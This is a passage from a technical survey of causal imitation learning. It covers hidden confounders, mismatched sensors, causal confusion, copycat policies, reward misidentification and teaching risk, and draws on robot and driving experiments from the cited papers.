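Kumor and colleagues prove that a task with several actions is imitable exactly when every action can meet one of these conditions. The second condition covers mistakes that a later action can correct. Suppose a driver changes lane because of a radio warning about a hazard, then chooses a speed according to the lane. A learner without the radio may pick the wrong lane, but it can still match the demonstrator by basing its speed on the hazard, provided it sees the hazard before choosing its speed and the lane affects the outcome only through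 the speed.

They also drew 10,000 random worlds for each of four small diagrams. For the three imitable diagrams, clones that used the observations selected by the criterion differed from the demonstrator in average performance by about 0.04% to 0.05%, mostly because of sampling error. Clones that used every available observation, or every available one that the demonstrator had used, were off by up to 0.27%. In most random worlds, choosing the wrong observations changed performance very little, although in the constructed example it halves the score. The criterion is therefore most useful for preventing large losses like that one.

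### Working backwards from known sensors

Because the highway drone doesn't record indicator lights, its footage makes other cars seem to give way whenever the following driver accelerates. Etesami and Geiger correct for this by using what engineers know about the recording sensors:

p(z, a, y) = Σ_x p(y | x) p(z, a, x)

Here z is the outcome, a the demonstrator's action, y the recorded reading and x the true state. The recordings supply the left side of the equation, and calibration supplies p(y | x), the probability of each reading in each state. Solving for p(z, a, x) then gives the effect of each action in each state, provided the demonstrator sometimes took that action in that state.

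Suppose the car ahead has its indicator on in 50 of 100 cases and always pulls out when it does. The following driver brakes in 45 of these cases but misses the light and accelerates in the other 5. In the 50 cases with the light off, the car ahead stays in its lane and the driver accelerates. The car ahead therefore pulls out in 5 of the 55 cases where the driver accelerates. A naive estimate that ignores the light puts the risk from accelerating at about 9%, but the risk is 100% when the light is on.

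If the drone records nothing about the light, the equation allows any risk from 0% to 100% for a car that is signalling. Now give the drone a poor light detector that reads "on" for 80% of lit indicators and 10% of unlit ones. The cases where the driver accelerated and the other car pulled out make up 5% of the total, with an "on" reading in 4% and an "off" reading in 1%. If p is the share of all cases in this group that had the light on, and r the share that had it off, then

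0.8p + 0.1r = 0.04 and 0.2p + 0.9r = 0.01

The only solution is p = 0.05 and r = 0, so the light was on every time. The same calculation for the cases with a clear lane shows that the light was always off. The detector is often wrong, but the engineers can recover the true risk of 100% because they know its error rate.

With fewer possible readings than states, there is usually a set of solutions rather than a single one. For example, a detector that picks up lights but can't tell indicators from brake lights would show what happens when no light is on, but not how the remaining cases divide between the two kinds of light. For variables with a limited number of values, Etesami and Geiger's algorithm computes the corners of this set, and every other solution is a weighted average of those corners.

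They also offer a simpler approximation, which estimates the outcome for each recorded reading and averages over the readings that a state can produce. Its average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

I(X; Z | A, Y)

This is the information the true state X still provides about the outcome Z once the action A and the reading Y are known. It is zero if the reading identifies the state.

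A small bound doesn't rule out a dangerous error. With no light detector, the approximation in the example puts the risk at 9% whether or not the light is on, and the bound is 0.24 bits. If the driver misses the light only once in 1,000 times, the bound falls to about 0.006 bits and the estimated risk to 0.1%, but the true risk with the light on is still 100%. The bound is small because it averages over what demonstrators do, and careful drivers hardly ever accelerate towards a signalling car.

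Etesami and Geiger tested their methods on drone recordings of German motorways. They estimated how one car's acceleration affects the acceleration of the car behind it 1.5 seconds later, after blurring the recorded state with a known random transformation and noise. A method that solves the linear version of the equation gave more variable results than the approximation, but was more accurate with enough data. This experiment left out indicator lights because nobody had recorded their true values. A separate simulation of imitation included them, but the engineers added a rule that restricts speeding up when the light is on, so part of the safety knowledge came from the engineers rather than the demonstrations.

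### Earlier history as an instrument

Some hidden influences are unknown to the demonstrator too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, illustrate the difference with airline tickets. The people who set the prices know about seasonal demand and special events, which are missing from the data. The recorded prices also reflect changes in operating costs that these people didn't know about at the time. A learner should try to infer the demand, but it shouldn't copy the effect of the costs as if it were part of the pricing policy. In symbols,

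recorded action = π_D(s, u) + e

where s is the recorded state, u is what only the demonstrator sees, and e is noise that nobody sees. If e affects the state as well as the action, cloning gives a biased policy.

Suppose a pilot flying a drone in gusty wind always steers back by the full amount of any drift. The drift is w + e, where w comes from earlier events and e from the current gust. The gust also shifts the recorded action by e, so the recorded action is −(w + e) + e = −w. If w and e are independent and have equal variance, an ordinary regression of action on drift gives a coefficient of −0.5. The clone therefore corrects only half of each drift, although the pilot corrected all of it.

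An instrument removes this bias. It is a variable that influences the state, has no connection to the noise and affects the action only through the state. In the example w qualifies, and comparing how action and drift each vary with w gives the correct coefficient of −1. Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps earlier, assuming that noise from that long ago is unrelated to the current noise. They look for a policy π_L that satisfies

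E[a_t − π_L(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

where a_t is the recorded action and h_t is the history of states and actions up to the current state. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate plausible continuations of the earlier history. It then trains the policy to predict the action from these continuations instead of the real ones, which contain the noise.

The policy it aims for is the average of the demonstrator's policy given the history, so the previous section's problem remains wherever the history doesn't reveal u. Over T steps, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most

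T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the training error, c measures how strongly the noise disturbs behaviour, and δ measures how much about u cannot be inferred from the history. The factor ν is larger for weaker instruments and grows with k because older history predicts the current state less well.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed known only to the demonstrator. With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL came closer to the demonstrator than the alternatives did. In the ticket task, plain cloning scored about as badly as random actions, and giving the clone the full history didn't help. DML-IL's advantage shrank as k grew. At k = 20 in the ticket task, it did little better than a method that ignores what only the demonstrator sees.

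The method needs noise that simply adds to the action, which Shao and colleagues consider unrealistic in much of healthcare. It also needs a value or upper limit for k, which data generally can't confirm. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with a test for whether a candidate instrument is valid in models where a hidden variable influences actions over several steps.

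### Two sensor sets that rarely run together

Sometimes the learner's sensors are good enough, but no demonstration includes their readings. *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of doctors who diagnose from expensive scans, while engineers want a system that works with cheaper devices. Using both on the same patient would connect the two kinds of data, but it costs too much to do often. The paper calls this problem heterogeneously observable imitation learning and assumes that the readings from either set of sensors fully determine the state. Every policy for one set then has an exact equivalent for the other, so the learner lacks only a way to translate between the two kinds of readings.

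Their method, IWRE, starts with an auxiliary policy that uses the demonstrator's sensors and may be mediocre. Engineers run it for a few episodes with both sets switched on. A classifier then learns to tell the demonstrations from these joint recordings, using only the demonstrator's sensors. If D is its probability that a situation and action came from the joint recordings, and it trained on equal amounts of both, the example gets the weight

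(1 − D)/D

An example with D = 0.25 counts three times because it is three times as common in the demonstrations. The learner then trains on the weighted examples as its own sensors recorded them, so it imitates the better parts of the auxiliary policy's behaviour.

Weighting can't help with situations that the auxiliary policy never reached. Cai and colleagues found such gaps in two simulated walking tasks. To address them, they train additional models to flag situations that may belong to the missing part of the demonstrations. When the learner reaches a flagged situation, it requests a reading from the expensive sensors to check.

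IWRE did best on six of eight tasks. In three Atari games, the demonstrator saw the screen and the learner read the game's 128 bytes of memory. The other five tasks used simulated robots, and the demonstrator and learner each received half of the usual measurements. Methods that never requested further readings from the demonstrator's sensors hardly improved on the auxiliary policy.

Gaps in the joint recordings are likely to matter most for safety. A mediocre policy may never get into the rare emergencies that a skilled demonstrator handled, so the recordings won't show what those emergencies look like to the learner's sensors. The learner has to discover this by acting. In these experiments it took 20 to 40 million steps, which is possible in a simulator but not with patients.

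### When the diagram is wrong or conditions change

All of these methods rely on knowledge that the demonstrations can't fully supply. If the driver in the horn example also responds to a cyclist's shout, and the engineers leave the cyclist out of the diagram, the test will wrongly classify the task as imitable. A wrong error rate for the light detector would also distort the estimated risk.

Ordinary testing may not expose such a mistake. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk through mazes in a hidden wind. The demonstrator knew which way it was facing, while the learner had a compass that the wind disturbed. The graphical criterion excludes the compass because it is a common effect of the robot's direction and the wind. Tagor and colleagues trained two versions of each of four imitation methods, one with every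 observation and one with only the selected ones.

When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, both versions performed about equally well, and the compass sometimes helped. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal after the wind changed.

| | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 88% | 56% |
| Four methods without the compass | 74% to 91% | 7% to 59% |
| Four methods with the compass | 0% | 0% |

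An engineer who tested only in the original wind would have had no reason to remove the compass. But removing it isn't always worthwhile. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the disturbance to 15% of its original strength, three of the four methods reached about 80% in the medium maze with the compass, close to the versions without it.

In the experiment, the learner isn't given the robot's true direction, so the task isn't strictly imitable and the theory doesn't guarantee the good results. Tagor and colleagues knew the correct diagram because they had built the simulation. They also assumed that hidden influences fade within a few steps, to keep the calculation manageable over 1,000 steps or more. They note that a persistent hidden goal, or another road user's intentions, would violate this assumption.

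Even with a correct diagram and unchanged conditions, a close match on average can hide a rare failure. Imitability guarantees equal performance only if the learner has learned P(x | z) exactly, which takes unlimited data. In the tail-light experiment, an L1 distance of 0.0018 was an excellent result, but it allows the probability of any particular outcome to differ by up to 0.0009. If that outcome were a crash, the demonstrator could crash once in a million trips and the learner about once in 1,100, with the same L1 distance. To find out whether the learner handles a rare hazard, engineers have to test it on that hazard separately.

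## Causal confusion and the misuse of history

The deaf car goes wrong because it lacks something the demonstrator perceives, but a learner can also go wrong because it receives something the demonstrator doesn't act on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two identical networks, A and B, learn from the same recordings, except that the dashboard is covered in B's images. Both predict the driver's recorded actions accurately, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

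Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second, and once a minute the driver brakes for three seconds because of a pedestrian. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only 2 of the minute's 600 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. A learner that responds to the pedestrian, but starts and stops braking half a second late, is wrong in 10 frames, so behaviour cloning favours the light. On the road, however, a learner that follows the light never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the learner brakes.

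In the recording, the light and the driver's next action are correlated because both depend on what was happening a moment earlier. Once the learner drives, its own actions control the light, which no longer indicates whether a pedestrian is there. The learner needs P(brake | do(light on)), and switching the light on by hand would not change whether the driver brakes. The pedestrian is visible throughout, so the learner has all the information it needs to brake safely, but it has learned to brake in response to the light instead.

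### Better predictions, worse driving

To find out how easily this happens, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's input in five simple tasks. Two were control problems, in which the learner had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley (MountainCar) or make a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). The input for these was a list of numbers that included the previous action, and a comparison learner received random noise instead of that action. The other three were Atari games, where a symbol on the screen showed the previous action and the comparison learner saw the ordinary screen. Both learners had identical networks and the same demonstrations.

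The learners that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the comparison learners, or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted new demonstrations better than the comparison learners but scored lower when they played, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data and does badly on new examples.

The same pattern appears in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The learners drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using an overhead view, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

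| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary so much that the true ratio could be well above or below two. But all three driving measures got worse while prediction improved, so the model that predicted better drove more dangerously, as at the blind corner. New demonstrations can't expose the mistake, because the demonstrator's past actions are correlated with the next one there too.

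### Testing every possible set of causes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to learn a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, which for 30 inputs is over a billion. A single network can represent all of them. Each set is a list G of n ones and zeros, and the network computes its action from

[X ⊙ G, G]

Here X ⊙ G is the input with every excluded entry set to zero, and the second G marks which entries are excluded. G changes at random during training, so the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from any subset of the inputs. In the car example, one setting of G gives a policy that relies on the light, and another gives a policy that relies on the pedestrian.

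Engineers can then choose between these policies in two ways. They can run some of them and record the total reward of each attempt. A linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the next attempts favour the inputs that seem to help. Or they can find the situations where the policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off, and ask the demonstrator what to do there.

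Running the policies identified the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. A standard method that learns through practice to match the demonstrator's behaviour needed about 1,500 attempts on Hopper. Asking the demonstrator also worked on both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. Running the policies improved the score in all three Atari games, but asking the demonstrator didn't help there.

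The method needs inputs that each describe a separate feature of the world. If one number encodes both the brake light and the pedestrian, removing the light also removes the pedestrian. For the games, the researchers trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that were as separate as possible, and this lowered performance somewhat even without the misleading symbol. They tested the method only in simplified settings. On real roads, running every plausible policy would mean giving control of the car to the one that relies on the brake light, so engineers would need a simulator or a person ready to take over.

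### The copycat problem

This error can occur even when the input doesn't include the previous action, because a network can infer what the driver just did from how the car moved between two successive camera frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts this whole recording correctly except for the moment the car starts moving, but a car that follows this policy never drives off.

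Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the history makes past actions easy to recover. To look for it, they trained learners on six simulated robot bodies. The learners saw joint positions but not speeds, so they needed at least two frames to tell how fast anything was moving. The researchers then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The prediction error was between 3 and nearly 40 times smaller for the learners than for the demonstrators, so the learners were repeating themselves much more. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some running robots never started to move.

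Their remedy needs only the recordings. The learner has an encoder, which summarises the recent frames as a list of numbers e, and a decoder, which chooses the action from e. A third network, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action from e, and the encoder trains to prevent this. Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far, because the next action is usually similar and the decoder still has to predict it. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, and the encoder maximises

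H(a_(t−1) | e_t, a_t)

This is the remaining uncertainty about the previous action, given the summary and the next action. Training then doesn't reward the encoder for discarding information that the two actions share. Another penalty limits the total information in the summary.

The table shows the average reward for three of the bodies.

| | Walker | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 363 | 275 | −38 |
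| Cloning from two frames | 592 | 293 | 820 |
| Two frames with the adversary and penalty | 1,296 | 1,086 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 701 | 978 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 2,170 | 1,120 | 1,270 |
| Demonstrator | 2,428 | 1,780 | 1,336 |

History helped these learners even though they misused it, most clearly on the Half-Cheetah, so discarding it would have been a mistake. The adversary helped further, but DAgger with 1,000 queries did better on all three bodies. On the simulated humanoid, the learner with the adversary scored only 671, against the demonstrator's 4,963. Wen and colleagues also report that the improvement was not yet significant for learners that work from images, as a car with cameras would have to.

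### When the cause is hidden and history is the only clue

In the dashboard and traffic-light examples, the learner can see the real cause. In other cases, it has to infer the cause from what has happened so far, as when a driver takes over an unfamiliar car and learns how strong the brakes are by using them. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a game adapted from Ortega and colleagues, who also described the prize and the frog in two boxes.

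The game has five levers (the "arms" of a bandit machine), and the same one is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the player receives a plus if the lever was correct and a minus if it wasn't, but the feedback is sometimes wrong. The demonstrator knows the correct lever and nearly always pulls it. The learner must infer it from the feedback, which is possible in principle because it can try every lever many times without lasting harm.

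Let c be the correct lever, a_i the lever pulled at step i, f_i the feedback and h the history so far. An off-policy learner, which trains only on the demonstrator's recordings, estimates the correct lever by

p_off(c | h) ∝ p(c) Π_i π_D(a_i | c) P(f_i | a_i, c)

An on-policy learner, which practises the game itself, arrives at

p_on(c | h) ∝ p(c) Π_i P(f_i | a_i, c)

The only difference is the factor π_D(a_i | c), the probability that the demonstrator would have pulled that lever given c. As with the two boxes, a choice is evidence only if the demonstrator made it, so the factor must be left out when the learner pulls the levers.

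Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and each of the others 1.25% of the time, and 20% of the feedback is wrong. The learner first pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback.

| | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the lever it pulled | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Weight for each other lever | 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the pulled lever is correct | 83% | 6% |

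The feedback was negative, yet the off-policy learner is now 83% sure that it guessed right, because it treats its own guess as the choice of someone who knew the right lever. It will probably pull the same lever again. A second negative result then multiplies the odds of that lever over any other by 19, so failure makes the learner more certain. Swamy and colleagues ran the game for 2,000 steps. Where the off-policy learner failed, it kept repeating its first pull, which they call latching, and was right in one episode out of five, as if it had received no feedback.

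Small changes in the game decide whether latching occurs. In the example, if only 1% of the feedback were wrong, each minus would multiply the odds by 0.77, and the learner would eventually give up a wrong lever. At 2% the factor is 1.55, and the learner stays with the wrong lever. Swamy and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in their simulations. They also found that careless demonstrators cause less latching, because a pull by someone who often errs is weaker evidence. This is unfortunate for safety, because engineers usually look for the most reliable demonstrators. The on-policy learner eventually matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

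### When practice lets the learner recover

Swamy and colleagues generalise this result to tasks with a hidden context, such as the strength of the brakes, that stays the same throughout an episode. They compare the average reward per step of demonstrator and learner as the episode becomes very long. The difference is at most

- ε_on × H for on-policy training with a demonstrator who supplies corrections
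- ε_rew for methods that practise in the environment or a simulator until their behaviour matches the demonstrations
- the sum of the errors at every step for behaviour cloning.

Here ε_on and ε_rew are the errors that remain in the long run, and H bounds the performance lost while recovering from a mistake. The first two bounds exclude errors that the learner has stopped making. The bound for cloning includes these early errors, and Swamy and colleagues prove that in some tasks they continue to reduce the learner's performance.

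For the on-policy learner to match the demonstrator, it must eventually be able to infer whatever matters about the context from the history, and the errors of some available policy must shrink to zero as the history grows. With a correcting demonstrator, the learner must also be able to recover from early mistakes with limited loss of performance. A horn doesn't meet the first condition because it sounds only for a moment and earlier horns don't help predict the next one. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier proofs that some hidden confounders make imitation impossible.

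The guarantee also does not rule out accidents. Each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, so a single accident has a negligible effect on the average over a long enough episode. A learner that discovers its brakes are weak only when it hits the car in front still meets the guarantee, provided it can keep driving and does so well afterwards.

Tests with two simulated robots agreed with the theory. In one, a robot had to run at a speed that only the demonstrator knew, while the learner received a signal that it was too slow or too fast. Adding five steps of history, which should have helped the learner find the right speed, lowered the reward of behaviour cloning. DAgger showed no such sharp decline and, with enough training, predicted the demonstrator's actions better with history than without.

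### Whether recordings alone can be enough

Swamy and colleagues conclude that preventing latching requires interaction with the environment, and that strong guarantees are therefore hard to give for remedies that use only recordings, such as the adversary of Wen and colleagues. They also caution that good results in simulation may not carry over to real problems. Their proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that such a remedy must fail on a particular robot.

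A more limited guarantee is possible when the real cause is visible. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for identifying misleading inputs without a reward or further questions to the demonstrator. Engineers choose the starting state of each demonstration at random, then keep an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the demonstrator's actions soon afterwards. A pedestrian's starting position affects the image and the braking, so the learner keeps the pedestrian as an input. The brake light at the first moment doesn't depend on where the pedestrian is, so the learner ignores it. The random start matters because otherwise the recordings might happen to begin with the light on whenever a pedestrian is near.

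Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this procedure never removes a true cause of the demonstrator's actions if the inputs describe separate features, the demonstrator isn't fooled by irrelevant ones, and the causal relations stay the same over time. It may keep some misleading inputs, but that is probably the safer error, since a learner whose inputs no longer include pedestrians can't be repaired by further training on those inputs. The method was designed for visible distractions, so it doesn't contradict what Swamy and colleagues say about hidden contexts. The method also requires control over how each recording starts, which engineers don't have with existing driving logs.

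More recent robot experiments show that an offline remedy can backfire. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code on buttons that change places every time. The robot has to remember how many digits it has entered, so they added a training loss for predicting that number from the history. The network's predictions improved on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

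They attribute this to the demonstrations' limited coverage. People who demonstrate a task rarely miss a button, so the recordings contain few of the histories that a clumsier robot produces, and the network can learn to count in a way that works only for smooth performances. Training the robot to predict its next 50 actions instead of its next 10 helped, perhaps because repeating the last action predicts the next 50 poorly. Between the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, the network's error in judging its progress grew 7.2-fold when it predicted 10 actions and 2.9-fold when it predicted 50.

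Their own method replaces the full history with a few important moments, such as each button press, which a general vision-language model picks out. The policy then receives the same history for two attempts that differ only in fumbles. On four tasks with real robots, the method's success rates were 70% higher than those of the best alternative. It uses ordinary recordings and no corrections, so offline remedies can help even without a guarantee. But someone has to decide in advance which moments matter, and *Workspace Models* (2026) points out that consulting a large vision-language model during the task causes significant delay.

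### The same error in learned rewards

Inferring what people want, instead of copying their actions, doesn't prevent causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards learned from comparisons, where someone looks at two attempts at a task and says which is better. The usual model gives the probability that attempt B beats attempt A as

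exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the total reward of an attempt. Training finds the reward that best explains the choices, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximizes it.

In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch a person's itch. A program used the true reward to make 52,326 comparisons for each task, so the comparisons contained no human error. The learned reward's inputs included all the necessary information.

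| Task | Correct predictions of new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards could distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but they also relied on accidental patterns. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward relied on the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the examples. In every task, the learned reward scored the robot's bad policy above a good one, so better optimisation would only have made the behaviour worse.

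The hidden-feature case is the most relevant to mismatched senses. In another test of the feeding task, the preferences still depended on whether food reached the person's mouth, but the learner couldn't observe the food. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Yet a robot that also couldn't observe the food succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward.

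The robot could therefore feed someone without observing the food, but it had to observe the food to learn that spills mattered. When it was trained on the true reward, each spill lowered its score, so it learned to move carefully even though it couldn't observe the food. The learned reward didn't account for spills. An engineer who checks only whether the robot's sensors are good enough for the task could miss this problem.

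Tien and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results. A penalty for straying from situations like those in the training data made performance worse. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching task but not the feeding task, where the main error involved the distance to the mouth, an input the robot needed. In the scratching task, more data and larger networks had not made up for the lack of an input that directly indicated a successful scratch, but adding that input helped a great deal.

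### Telling the learner what the person attended to

If recordings don't distinguish the real cause from something that accompanies it, the demonstrator can point it out. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use eye tracking for this. While a person plays or drives, a device records where they look. Each frame then gets a map with bright spots at the places the person looked at around that time, including slightly later, because people often look at things just before they become important. The training loss is

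imitation loss + λ × (network's activity map − gaze map)²

The activity map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest response in the network, and λ sets how much the gaze counts. The learner doesn't need gaze data after training.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. Compared with behaviour cloning, gaze raised the score by an average of 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action. The 179% improvement in the paper's abstract compares these gains with those of other methods, and isn't an increase in the score. Gaze only partly undid the harm from displaying the previous action. In the shooting game DemonAttack, the display reduced cloning's score from 734 to 263, and gaze raised it only to 437.

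Driving in the CARLA simulator is closer to a safety test. The learner with gaze data was trained on 71 minutes of human driving in ten kinds of situation. Its driving score was 8.2% higher than cloning's on familiar routes and 8.5% higher in unfamiliar weather and lighting. The score combines collisions, progress along the route and other measures, so the gain doesn't show how many collisions the gaze data prevented.

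Gaze data shows where a person looked but not what they were looking for. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of frames rather than in one part of the image. The method could also teach a learner to repeat the demonstrator's oversights. If the driver never looked at a cyclist whom the camera recorded, the gaze map is dark where the cyclist appears, and training discourages the network from responding to the cyclist.

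*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) has the person explain more deliberately. Its example is a robot learning to pick up a cup that always has a bowl beside it. Suppose the bowl is always 20 cm to the left. "Reach for the cup" and "reach 20 cm to the right of the bowl" then fit every demonstration equally well, and so does any weighted average of the two. A robot that gives both rules equal weight will miss the cup by 15 cm if someone moves the bowl by 30 cm.

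Dai and colleagues prove the general point for linear policies. Let M be the table of recorded inputs and W* the weights that describe the person's real policy. If the inputs always vary together, other weights W* + V, with MV = 0, predict the same actions. More demonstrations with the bowl in the same place can't determine V, so the missing information has to come from another source.

In CIVIL, people stick small markers on the objects that matter and describe what they are doing while they demonstrate a task. Software finds these objects in the video and blacks out the rest, and the robot learns from the edited images. It also learns to predict the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or instructions.

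Ten people taught a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers trained each method on about seven minutes of this data. The robot trained with markers and speech succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning, although it had learned from fewer demonstrations. The tests used only nine arrangements, each repeated with three trained robots, and eight of the ten people had interacted with robots before.

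In a simulation, the robot learned to pick up a block from the left and right sides of a table. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle as well, whereas the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL had an advantage because it also used extra images that showed the block in new positions, without a demonstration. Such images would be useful for teaching about hazards, since a person could point out a hot pan in many kitchens without having to act out a near miss in each one. But a marker on a hot pan won't help a camera that can't tell it from a cold one, unless something visible, such as steam, goes with the heat.

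### Large robot policies still take shortcuts

Modern robot policies still make errors of this kind, although they train on much more varied data than the early learners and some build on models pretrained on images and language. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, making that book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. An analysis then identified the demonstrations that caused the failures, and success rose to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the data. The analysis required results from the robot's own attempts as well as the demonstrations.

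Data about the position of a robot's own arm can mislead it as the dashboard light does, because the position often reveals which step of the task comes next. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests in which a robot, controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements, had to pack a lemon and then a mangosteen. When the mangosteen was missing, the robot packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen should have been. When the lemon was already in the basket at the start, the robot often froze, apparently because the image matched the second step while the arm's position matched the first. The robot had learned the sequence of movements without learning to check that the object was there.

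Removing the arm's position from the policy's input isn't a general solution. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports that some researchers have found that this makes policies less dependent on familiar positions, provided that wrist cameras show enough and the robot plans its movements relative to the gripper. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), however, a policy without this input matched recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full policy but failed when it controlled the robot. The researchers restarted its failed attempts just before or during the grasp. The full policy rescued 94.4% and 91.7% of them, while the policy without the arm's position rescued only 5.6%. Prediction error again failed to reveal the problem, although this time the learner had too little information.

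A history of arm positions can also be useful. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) found that a policy given the last eight positions was more likely to complete late steps of a task. When the researchers replaced the history with eight copies of the current position, the policy's actions changed most around the transitions between steps, where knowing what has just happened should matter most.

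Whether one kind of history helps may depend on what other history the robot remembers. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), robots that remembered only past images completed 60.6% of tasks on average. Adding past arm positions barely changed the average (60.9%), but success fell from 80% to 46% at ranking blocks and from 100% to 70% at covering them, while other tasks improved. Adding past actions instead raised the average to 68.4%, even though copycat learners misuse past actions. Adding both raised it to 72.7%, and the robots covered the blocks every time.

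## Measuring how much of the true reward the learner's features miss

The feeding robot that couldn't observe the food learned a reward that ignored spills. A gap like this matters more when more of the true reward depends on features the learner lacks. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure this dependence with a quantity called the teaching risk.

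In their model, each state s has a list of features φ(s), such as how much progress a car is making and how much ice is under its wheels. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here w is the list of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix. This matrix can leave features out, as when a car has no ice sensor, or mix several into one reading.

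For a policy π, let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature over time, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is then w · μ(π). The learner doesn't know w, so it looks for a policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's after passing through A. Several inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do this.

Some changes in the features make no difference to the learner's readings, because A sends them to zero. The teaching risk is the largest component of w in any of these directions:

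ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

It is 0 if the learner's readings capture everything the reward depends on, and 1 if they capture none of it. (*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses the same term for something else, a function of the learned and intended parameters that the teacher tries to minimise.)

Suppose progress has a weight of 0.6 and ice exposure a weight of −0.8, and the learner detects only progress. The only change it can't detect is a change in ice exposure, so the teaching risk is 0.8. The demonstrator makes 10 units of progress with 1 unit of ice exposure, which earns a true reward of 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. A learner that makes the same progress with 6 units of ice exposure has matched the demonstration perfectly as far as it can tell, but it earns 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, which is 4 less than the demonstrator because of the 5 extra units of ice exposure.

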